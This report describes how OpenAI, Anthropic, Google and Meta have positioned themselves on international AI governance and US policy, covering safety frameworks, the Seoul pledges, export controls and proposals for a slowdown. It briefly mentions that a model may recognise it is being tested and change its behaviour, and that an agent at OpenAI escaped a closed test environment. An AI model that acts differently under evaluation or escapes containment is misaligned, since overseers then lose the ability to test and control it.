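# Where frontier AI companies stand on international AI governance and US participation

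## What did the companies first propose and promise?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. All four have their headquarters in California, so American law applies to them most directly. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google builds Gemini, largely in its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and became known in the field for its Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. Since 2023 the four companies have said a good deal about how states should govern advanced AI across borders and what part the United States should take. Any international rules would mainly affect these companies, and they hold much of the evidence that rule-makers would need.

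International governance can take several forms, which differ greatly in force. A binding treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, but it affects companies only when those states pass their own laws. An inspectorate is a standing organisation whose staff check whether members keep their promises. It usually requires a treaty, since few states admit foreign inspectors without one. In a standards forum, governments, companies or technical experts agree on common tests and definitions, which nobody has to adopt unless a law or contract requires it. A voluntary pledge, in which a company announces what it will do, is weaker still because the main penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. A company can favour one of these forms and oppose another, so we learn little from hearing that it "supports international governance".

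AI companies cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, more often than any other inspectorate. It had more than 170 member states in 2023, according to Quartz. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material and sites to the agency. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material and compare the results with the state's accounts. If the two do not match, or the state refuses access, the agency's board can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. The agency can withdraw its technical help, but it cannot impose sanctions or shut a plant. Those decisions fall to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

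### OpenAI's proposal of May 2023

The companies' best-known early proposal for an international body came from OpenAI. On 22 May 2023, its co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published the post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean AI dramatically more capable than even human-level general AI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outdo experts in most fields and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. Altman had asked Congress a week earlier for a new US agency to license large models, and the post proposed a similar idea at the international level.

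The first element of OpenAI's proposal was coordination among the leading developers, to keep the work safe and give society time to adapt to the results. OpenAI suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of, or that the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI capability grows each year, backed by a new international organisation. A joint project would absorb the competitors, perhaps including OpenAI, while a yearly limit would leave them in business but slow them all down. OpenAI stated no preference between the two and gave no figure for the limit.

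A yearly limit would also need a measure of capability growth, which is hard to define. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depends on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to apply. Rival companies and governments would be unlikely to find it easier to settle on a shared measure than Anthropic did to define one for its own use.

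The second element is the authority itself, which OpenAI expected the world to need eventually. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the processing power used in training). OpenAI said the authority would be able to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and levels of security. The power over deployment goes well beyond the powers of the IAEA, which checks a state's accounts of its nuclear material but does not decide whether a reactor may run. OpenAI's body would therefore combine an international inspectorate with something like a national licensing office.

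Two preparatory steps would lead there. Companies could first adopt, voluntarily, parts of what such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then put those parts into force. OpenAI wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and to leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. (The post's third element, the technical means of making a superintelligence safe, was and is a research problem.)

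OpenAI proposed a broad exemption that would let companies and open-source projects build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. It judged that the systems of 2023 carried risks on the scale of other internet technologies, so everything it then sold would have been exempt. The proposal would therefore have had little effect on the company in the short run. It may have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would accept once the rules applied to its own products.

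OpenAI rejected stopping development. It expected large benefits, and it thought a halt would be risky and difficult because the cost of building superintelligence falls each year, the number of actors grows, and enforcement would take something like a global surveillance regime that might still fail. This argument is in tension with the post's proposal for an authority over every project above a threshold. Such an authority must also find projects that do not report themselves, and falling costs make those more numerous too. The best reply is that regulators can see very large projects more easily than small ones, so limiting only the largest projects needs less surveillance than a general ban, but this holds only while dangerous systems remain expensive to build.

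OpenAI also did not say which states would belong to the authority, how they would vote, or what would happen to a company or country that refused an inspection. It wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that. The post does not mention the United States. It refers only to "major governments around the world" and does not describe any of them as a leader or a rival.

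### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Enrichment plants are large industrial sites, and inspectors can weigh and seal uranium. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and inspectors cannot tell what it can do by looking at its weights. They have to test it, and the results are often ambiguous. When Anthropic (2026) explained its policy rewrite that February, it gave biological weapons as the example. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from the same year, adds that a model might recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a problem with no nuclear counterpart.

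In 2023 OpenAI proposed tracking compute and energy use, which it thought could help a great deal. This seems right for the largest training runs, which need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A fixed compute limit is less reliable over time, because algorithms improve. Suppose they become three times as efficient every year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration in a footnote to its policy. A developer who stays just below the limit could then do the equivalent of three times as much training after one year and nine times as much after two. To hold capability steady, the authority would have to cut the limit by two thirds each year, and it would soon be inspecting the small companies and open-source projects that OpenAI wanted to leave alone.

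The nuclear system also treats its leading powers differently from other countries. The 1968 treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States. These states accept IAEA inspection only at civilian sites they choose to offer, and the IAEA has never had inspection access to American weapons sites. Governments designed the system mainly to keep more countries from getting the bomb. The authority OpenAI proposed would have to begin with the leading AI developers, most of them American companies, so it would depend on the US government admitting inspectors to the country's most advanced AI projects.

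The agency has a mixed record even in nuclear oversight. Quartz pointed out that North Korea joined in 1974, left in 1994 and has also expelled inspectors. It also cited a 2019 complaint by the agency's director general that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making inspections hard to keep up with. This record suggests that the comparison is more useful for deciding what form an AI institution should take than for working out what its inspectors would do. It doesn't rule out an AI inspectorate, and the companies returned to the model in 2026.

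### The Seoul commitments

A year after OpenAI's post, a large part of the industry took something close to the first preparatory step the post had described. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the host governments of the UK and the Republic of Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary pledges in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed. Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates also signed, which gave the pledges a wider reach than any agreement among American firms. Other companies joined later.

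The text lists three outcomes. The first is that companies identify, assess and manage severe risks. Each company sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and describes how it will keep its models below them. The second is that companies hold themselves accountable by assigning roles and resources to this work. The third is that they are transparent to outsiders, including governments, though they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

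The companies made their strongest commitment under the first outcome, where each agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risks below its thresholds. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework, its rules for measuring severe risks and responding to them, by the next summit in the series. France held that summit in Paris in February 2025, and the United States declined to sign its declaration.

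The text does not give anyone the power to enforce it. Each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Home governments, which for these four companies means the US government, may have a say "as appropriate". A company may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher then leading an international scientific report on the subject, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it. He had some reason for caution, since the same article cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of four leading developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the early access to models they had agreed to at the previous summit.

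On the last day of the Seoul summit, 27 states and the European Union set out to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. The United States was among them, but China was not. Shared thresholds would have let outsiders hold every company to the same standard. Without them, each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

### Four frameworks and how they changed

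All four companies had published a framework by the deadline. Anthropic had issued its Responsible Scaling Policy eight months before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI (2023) had followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates its first edition to four days before the Seoul summit, and the second came out in the week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted. Only Meta (2025) started after signing. It published its framework a week before the Paris summit and described it as in line with the pledge, so Meta's is the only one of the four that plausibly exists because of Seoul.

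| Company | First edition | Later editions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | October 2024; March and May 2025; full rewrite on 24 February 2026; version 3.4 on 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 (beta) | Version 2 on 15 April 2025 |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | 4 February 2025; 22 September 2025; version 3.1 on 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Version 2 on 8 April 2026, under a new name |

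They did better than the signatories as a whole. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which the non-profit evaluation group compiled before the 2026 revisions, lists twelve published policies. Ten come from the original 16 signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai are missing. METR compares the contents of the policies, so its list doesn't show whether the companies follow them.

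Anthropic reviewed its first year and reported several small lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses had minimal effect on safety. It responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

The promise to hold back a model is harder to check than the publication date because the companies have kept changing the terms. Three of the four frameworks now allow a rival's conduct to change what the company requires of itself, an exception that is not in the Seoul text.

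OpenAI moved first, publishing its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April of that year. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier limit for release had been "medium risk". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, rates the new version as better organised and better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. It also objects that the framework is not much of a commitment because OpenAI gave no level of assurance for its safeguards.

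Anthropic broke most openly with its earlier promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic gave three reasons: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company. On the last point it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest standard of security for model weights currently unattainable. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless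 ones will set the pace.

Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay in some cases. It will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also hold back if all competitors at that level can show strong safety measures and its own are worse. The policy does not require a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation that worries most people. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

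In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it explains why publicly, and Anthropic gave its reasons at length. Anthropic also became more transparent, with risk reports every three to six months and outside review in some cases. But the new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul sentence on not developing a model at all.

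Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework adds earlier warning levels and recommends tighter security. It was still the newest edition in September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*. It also lets Google consider other companies' public models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Google reasons that its own release adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already available. For misuse risks, Google requires deployment safeguards only before outside release, and development can continue without them if security is adequate. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but finds that the governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgement.

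Meta's case is less clear-cut. In 2025, its framework's instruction for the highest risk category was "Stop development". In the edition that accompanied Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it is "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the new text permits development only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and the old text allowed work to resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards. Other changes make the framework stricter. Meta added loss of control to its list of catastrophic risks, and it now counts a model as dangerous if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe; previously, the model had to "uniquely enable" one. It also measures new dangers against a world without general-purpose AI, so a rival's reckless release no longer makes Meta's model look safer by comparison, at least at that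 stage of the assessment.

The frameworks still have some effect on what companies do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. In September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The companies made both decisions themselves, and the Seoul text gave no outside body the power to require them.

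Legislators have turned part of the pledge into law. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. The EU and two American states had thus begun the second preparatory step in OpenAI's 2023 post, in which countries would put the companies' voluntary measures into force. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that discussion of AI safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level.

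## What did the companies ask of the US government in 2025?

When governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, the United States had a new administration that saw AI largely as a contest with China. About sixty countries, including China, signed the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported, and cautioned against "excessive regulation", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

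Anthropic criticised the summit for nearly the opposite reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity in a statement on the company's website. He wanted the next one to address security risks, AI's effect on the economy, and the need for democracies to stay ahead. Vance could have agreed with the last point, and all four companies developed this point when they wrote to the US government that spring.

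The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) requested comments on a national AI Action Plan and received 10,068. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted the comments with a language model and read 45 closely. They found hardly any advocacy for safety in the industry's comments, with Anthropic a notable exception.

The companies were writing to an administration that had already announced its goal of "global dominance" in AI. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said the company was "crafting their communication to the audience", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. The submissions are therefore poor evidence of what the companies' leaders privately believed, though better evidence of what each company was willing to request in its own name.

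### Where "democratic AI" came from

Sam Altman had set out the idea in a Washington Post opinion article in July 2024, arguing that a democratic vision of AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one. He called on the United States and its allies to improve security, build more infrastructure, adopt a policy of commercial diplomacy, and develop new international models for setting norms. He again cited the IAEA as a model for setting norms, but now as one of several possibilities.

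That October, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in a personal essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure its chip supply, deny chips to adversaries, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Anthropic's submission cites the essay for its account of how capable AI may become, not for the entente proposal.

In its submission, OpenAI (2025) turned Altman's article into company policy. It defines democratic AI by three principles. The first two are a free market and freedom for developers and users, who must follow "common-sense technical standards" in return. The third is that governments should not use AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. None of these principles concerns voting, although in 2023 OpenAI had wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems. In 2025 it used "democratic"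 mainly to distinguish American-led AI from Chinese AI. The submission covers security, infrastructure and commercial diplomacy at length but omits Altman's proposal for new international institutions.

### The requests compared

Anthropic (2025) sent its proposals on 6 March. OpenAI's proposals and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) are both dated 13 March. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta, unlike its peers, did not publicise its requests. Meta did give Platformer a copy. The table compares the three companies that published their requests.

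| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | A "Compact for AI" among allies and partners | "Government-to-government agreements" against chip smuggling | Work with "aligned countries" on standards |
| Chip exports | Keep three tiers of countries but "eliminate country caps on compute" | Tighten, starting with "Controlling the H20 chips" | Current rule puts "disproportionate burdens" on US cloud providers |
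| International standards | "Represent American company interests" in standards bodies | No request | "Test once, run everywhere" |
| Foreign regulation | Stop "less innovative countries" imposing their copyright rules | No request | "Combat restrictive foreign AI barriers" |
| US testing institute | Perhaps "reimagining" it, with voluntary testing | "Preserve the AI Safety Institute" | Voluntary evaluations led by the Commerce Department |
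| New global AI body | No request | No request | No request; work through existing forums |

### Chips

The sharpest disagreement was over the AI diffusion rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced American chips almost freely, a large middle group faced caps, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo could not buy them. Customers in the middle group could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips without review.

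Anthropic asked the government to lower the threshold below which chip orders did not count towards a country's cap. An order just below the threshold was worth about $40 million, and a smuggler could avoid the cap by splitting a large purchase into several orders of that size or smaller. Anthropic also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before they hosted more than 50,000 chips. These countries would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

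Anthropic's request on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for sale to China, depends on the chip's usefulness for reinforcement learning. The H20 is worse than the H100 for the initial training of a model but very good at generating text. In reinforcement learning, a model generates a great deal of text as it makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The H20 can therefore still help to build a frontier model.

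Google sided with the exporters. It supported the security aims of the controls but said the diffusion rule might undermine American competitiveness. Google runs one of the cloud businesses that the rule would have burdened, while Anthropic stood to gain if Chinese rivals could not get chips. The two companies' policies differed even though Google owned 14% of Anthropic at the time, according to Transformer. They did agree that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau needed more resources.

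OpenAI's position was between theirs. The company wanted to put more countries in the top tier and reserve the middle tier for those with a record of letting chips leak to China. Countries entering the top tier would commit to democratic AI principles, so it is unclear which tier would include a repressive state that prevents leaks. On China, OpenAI was close to Anthropic. It suggested extending the controls to chips for large-scale text generation and reinforcement learning, which would probably cover the H20 without naming it.

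The Compact for AI would give its members easier access to capital and supply chains in return for adopting common standards to protect data centres. Over time it would compete with China's infrastructure alliances. The compact was meant to help allies build more AI, whereas in 2023 OpenAI had discussed international coordination as a way to limit how fast AI advanced.

### Open models

Meta spent most of its submission on open models. According to Platformer, it argued that export controls on them would "take the U.S. out of that race" and let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the standard that the world builds on. DeepSeek had released its R1 model for free that January. Meta also wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible and asked for an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic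 and Others Want*.

Anthropic, by contrast, requested "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". If these restrictions covered open models, they could end Meta's practice of posting weights online, since doing so exports them to everyone. But Anthropic did not specify which weights it meant, and the diffusion rule applied only to closed ones. OpenAI was doubtful about controls on weights, adding "if any" when it mentioned them.

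The evidence on this question is awkward for Meta. Anthropic found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner was obviously malicious, and it used the finding to argue for government testing rather than a ban. Developers also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Platformer pointed out that Meta had left out a relevant case, in which researchers used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

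Meta's later conduct also weakens its claim that open models were essential to American leadership. Its large Muse Spark model is proprietary. When the company returned to open models in August 2026, it released the Glimmer series of smaller models trained using Muse Spark, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

### Standards and foreign laws

Google offered the most developed international proposal of the three. It proposed a norm of "home government" testing, in which a company whose model had capabilities critical to national security would work with its own government on a narrow scientific assessment. Other countries would recognise the result and let the model into their markets without further government tests. Google also wanted the United States and aligned countries to agree on risk thresholds for frontier models, as governments had set out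 to do at Seoul.

Mutual recognition of this kind is common in trade, and it would spare companies from repeating dangerous-capability tests in dozens of countries. But Google wanted the American evaluations to be voluntary, so other governments would be giving up their own checks on Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude in exchange for an American test that the developer could decline or help to design. They might accept this if they trusted the testers and saw the results. Google did not explain what a country could do if it disagreed with the home government's verdict.

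Google and OpenAI both asked the US government to push back against foreign laws. Google said governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models, and it wanted American diplomats to deter them from doing so. It singled out disclosure rules like those contemplated in the EU, which it said could expose trade secrets and help attackers.

OpenAI concentrated on copyright. EU law lets rights holders opt their work out of AI training, and the UK was considering something similar. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would use the material anyway, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if its companies had to pay for licences. OpenAI is right that enforcement would be uneven, but it did not estimate how much the restricted data adds to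 a model.

### Who should test the models

In March 2025 the future of the US AI Safety Institute was uncertain. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, tested models under voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the institute and build on those agreements. Anthropic also said developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security.

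OpenAI stressed that participation should be "purely voluntary" and proposed that companies receive protection from liability in return, including from state laws on the safety of frontier models. Google did not name the institute, but asked the Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, to create voluntary evaluations. Of the three companies, only Anthropic left open the possibility of compulsory testing.

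Transformer judged Anthropic's submission stronger than Google's, and OpenAI's the weakest of the three. It complained that the five-page introduction by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, never mentioned AI risks. That is slightly unfair, since Lehane warned at some length about the risks of using DeepSeek. He did not discuss any risk from OpenAI's own models in the introduction, although the body of the submission briefly mentions cyber, chemical and biological threats.

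### What the Action Plan took up

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists, among the plan's international subjects, exports of the complete AI "stack" to allies, tighter and better aligned export controls, and American leadership in international governance bodies.

OpenAI got much of its export strategy. The government would work with American companies to offer allies "full stack AI export packages" of models, hardware and software, to make US technology the global standard, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The diffusion rule's three tiers were gone, because the Commerce Department had announced in May that it would rescind the rule. That decision suited Google and made Anthropic's proposed amendments to the rule moot.

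Meta did at least as well from the plan, which made it a top priority to "encourage open-source and open-weight AI" (VentureBeat, *Why open source AI became an American national priority*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, applauded the strategy (Fox Business, *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*). Meta formally endorsed the plan in September, when it offered Llama to allied governments (Meta, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, 2025).

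Anthropic got some of what it asked for. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company said many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, and it welcomed the emphasis on safety testing. It still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, as Anthropic had wanted, but agreed to let them resume shortly before the plan came out.

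Most of the companies had asked for things the administration already favoured, so these matches do not prove that they changed its mind. The decision on H20 exports is a better test of influence because Anthropic's request would have closed a large market to Nvidia. The government restricted sales of the chip to China, then reversed that decision.

The administration criticised multilateral bodies but did not propose leaving them. The plan names the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy democracies), the G7 and the G20 among the organisations that had put forward AI governance frameworks. The administration objected that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them. The plan directs the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in such bodies to promote innovation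 and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. Google had asked the government to do almost exactly this at the OECD. The plan does not include the mutual recognition of tests that Google proposed, or any new international institution.

### The European code as a test

Two weeks before the plan appeared, the European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers transparency and copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in other ways. Signing therefore shows whether a company will work within detailed foreign rules, though it adds fairly little burden.

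OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Anthropic said that it advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and much of it resembled what the company already did under its own safety framework. OpenAI said signing was part of its commitment to European users and linked it to its plans for infrastructure in Europe. Google warned that the Act and the code could slow European AI, and it repeated its March complaint about trade secrets. OpenAI and Google had asked Washington to resist such rules, but they accepted them once they were a condition of doing business in a large market.

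The March draft had already stopped requiring companies to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination in every case and reduced the amount of information they had to share, according to Transformer. Industry groups still objected to its outside risk assessments.

Meta refused on 18 July. Kaplan said that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. AI Magazine (2025) was sympathetic and described a wider problem of rules lagging behind the technology. But on the same day the EU issued guidelines to clarify terms in the Act, including when a company counts as a provider of a general-purpose model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the guidelines also exempted some open-source models from certain provisions. They address part of Kaplan's objection about legal uncertainty, but not his objection that the code goes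 beyond the Act. They help less with Meta's largest models, because the Act's open-source exemption excludes models that pose systemic risk.

Meta's refusal fit its record. In 2022 and 2023 it lobbied for open-source exemptions and against strict obligations for general-purpose models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Its conduct in the EU matched what it told the US government more closely than OpenAI's or Google's did.

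### OpenAI's letter of October 2025

In September, OSTP (2025) asked the public to say by 27 October which regulations the government should reform to promote AI. In a letter to the office dated 27 October, OpenAI (2025) wrote mostly about electricity, and its main request was for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year.

In the letter, OpenAI also proposed a new role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department had renamed from the AI Safety Institute in June. OpenAI wanted CAISI to "guard against burdensome international regulations". CAISI would coordinate with NIST, the State Department and other agencies so that the United States took consistent positions in international standards bodies, and advise American companies on how to take part. In March, OpenAI had asked for American representation in these bodies without naming an agency to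 lead it. The letter, written three months after OpenAI signed the European code, did not specify which regulations the company considered burdensome.

This would give CAISI two conflicting roles. The centre tests American models for dangerous capabilities, and foreign governments would have to trust its findings for anything like Google's "home government" scheme to work. They would have less reason to do so if the centre also had to protect American companies from foreign rules. OpenAI added that federal regulations "should not outpace consensus-based standards", which would give the companies that help write those standards some influence over the timing of the law as well.

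In its letter, OpenAI also asked for a general authorisation that would let vetted people test whether a model helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons without a lengthy licence application. Under US export law, a company may need a licence to share sensitive technical information with a foreign national, even inside the United States, which can delay these tests. The authorisation could make cooperation on safety easier.

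## What kind of international body do the companies want now?

In 2025 the companies mostly wanted the US government to help them build faster. By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted a way for the world to slow AI development. The reason was the prospect of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human help. No company had got that far, but AI was doing a growing share of the work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026).

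### June: a slowdown that others can check

Anthropic wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that society and safety research could keep up, but it did not ask for a pause. A pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each with proof that the others had stopped. If the means of checking existed, Anthropic "expect[s]" that it would slow down or pause along with the rest, which is weaker than a promise to do so.

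Anthropic thinks that a company pausing alone would do little except change which company leads, and might let the least cautious developers catch up. It used much the same reasoning in February when it dropped its own promise to pause. The argument is more convincing for a long pause than for a short one. OpenAI has since reported that it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, so a leading company can evidently pause alone for a while without losing too much.

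Anthropic acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and whoever cheats could take the lead. Its example of a success is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missiles being destroyed. AI inspectors would have a harder task than counting missiles, because they would have to work out what the chips in a data centre are computing, which the owner would not want to show them. Anthropic also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would rule on disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* described the idea as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argued that the race cannot slow down.

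Four days later OpenAI published its own plan, *Built for broad benefit*. In it, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". This revives OpenAI's 2023 proposal in less detail. The authority proposed then would have inspected AI systems and restricted their deployment, but OpenAI did not say what powers the new organisation would have, who would belong to it or when it would be set up. In the same post, OpenAI listed an automated AI researcher as its first goal and thought that AI systems might do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. To be able to slow that work, the organisation would have to be ready within about two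 years.

Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, then took the subject to heads of government at a G7 lunch in Evian on 17 June. Each asked for cooperation among democracies, led by the United States. That is a narrower group than the "multiple countries" in Anthropic's post, since the G7 does not include China.

### July: three American designs

Altman was more specific in a Financial Times article on 1 July, proposing a US-led forum that would grant access to those who follow its rules. Exclusion would serve as a penalty, which OpenAI's plan of 8 June lacked. If access means American models and chips, exclusion would hurt a country that depends on them but matter much less to one that can download a good Chinese model for free. It would also be a poor way to penalize an American developer, which already has the technology.

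Hassabis followed on 14 July with an essay proposing an industry-funded standards body. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. He wanted the United States to lead the body but did not want a new federal agency, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block a release. He compares it to the aviation regulator. These proposals came from individual executives and did not bind any company, although Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all later worked on a version of Hassabis's idea.

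### What each model would bring with it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, and the manufacturer has to show that the design is safe. An AI agency modeled on the FAA would put the burden of proof on the developer. The weakness of this approach is that the FAA relies on manufacturers' expertise and lets their employees do much of the checking, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months. An AI agency would probably depend on developers at least as much, because few people outside them know how to test a frontier model.

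Aviation also has an international body, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that sets minimum standards but cannot ground an aircraft. Countries usually accept each other's certificates but keep the right to stop doing so. After the second 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China grounded the plane first, European regulators followed the next day, and the United States acted the day after that. Google's 2025 proposal for "home government" testing left open what a country could do if it distrusted the home regulator. Under the aviation model, that country could shut its own market to the product.

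FINRA is a private body funded by its members' fees, so it can pay more than a government office. It can also fine firms and expel them from the business, but its power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. A frontier AI body might have fewer than ten members and could lose a large part of its budget if one left. The body would have no international role unless its founders added one.

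Of the three models, only the International Atomic Energy Agency gives other countries a vote, and only it would require the United States to admit foreign inspectors. The organisation OpenAI proposed on 8 June is the closest to this model. The proposals from Evian onwards moved away from it, towards American institutions that other countries could follow or join.

### OpenAI's autumn proposals

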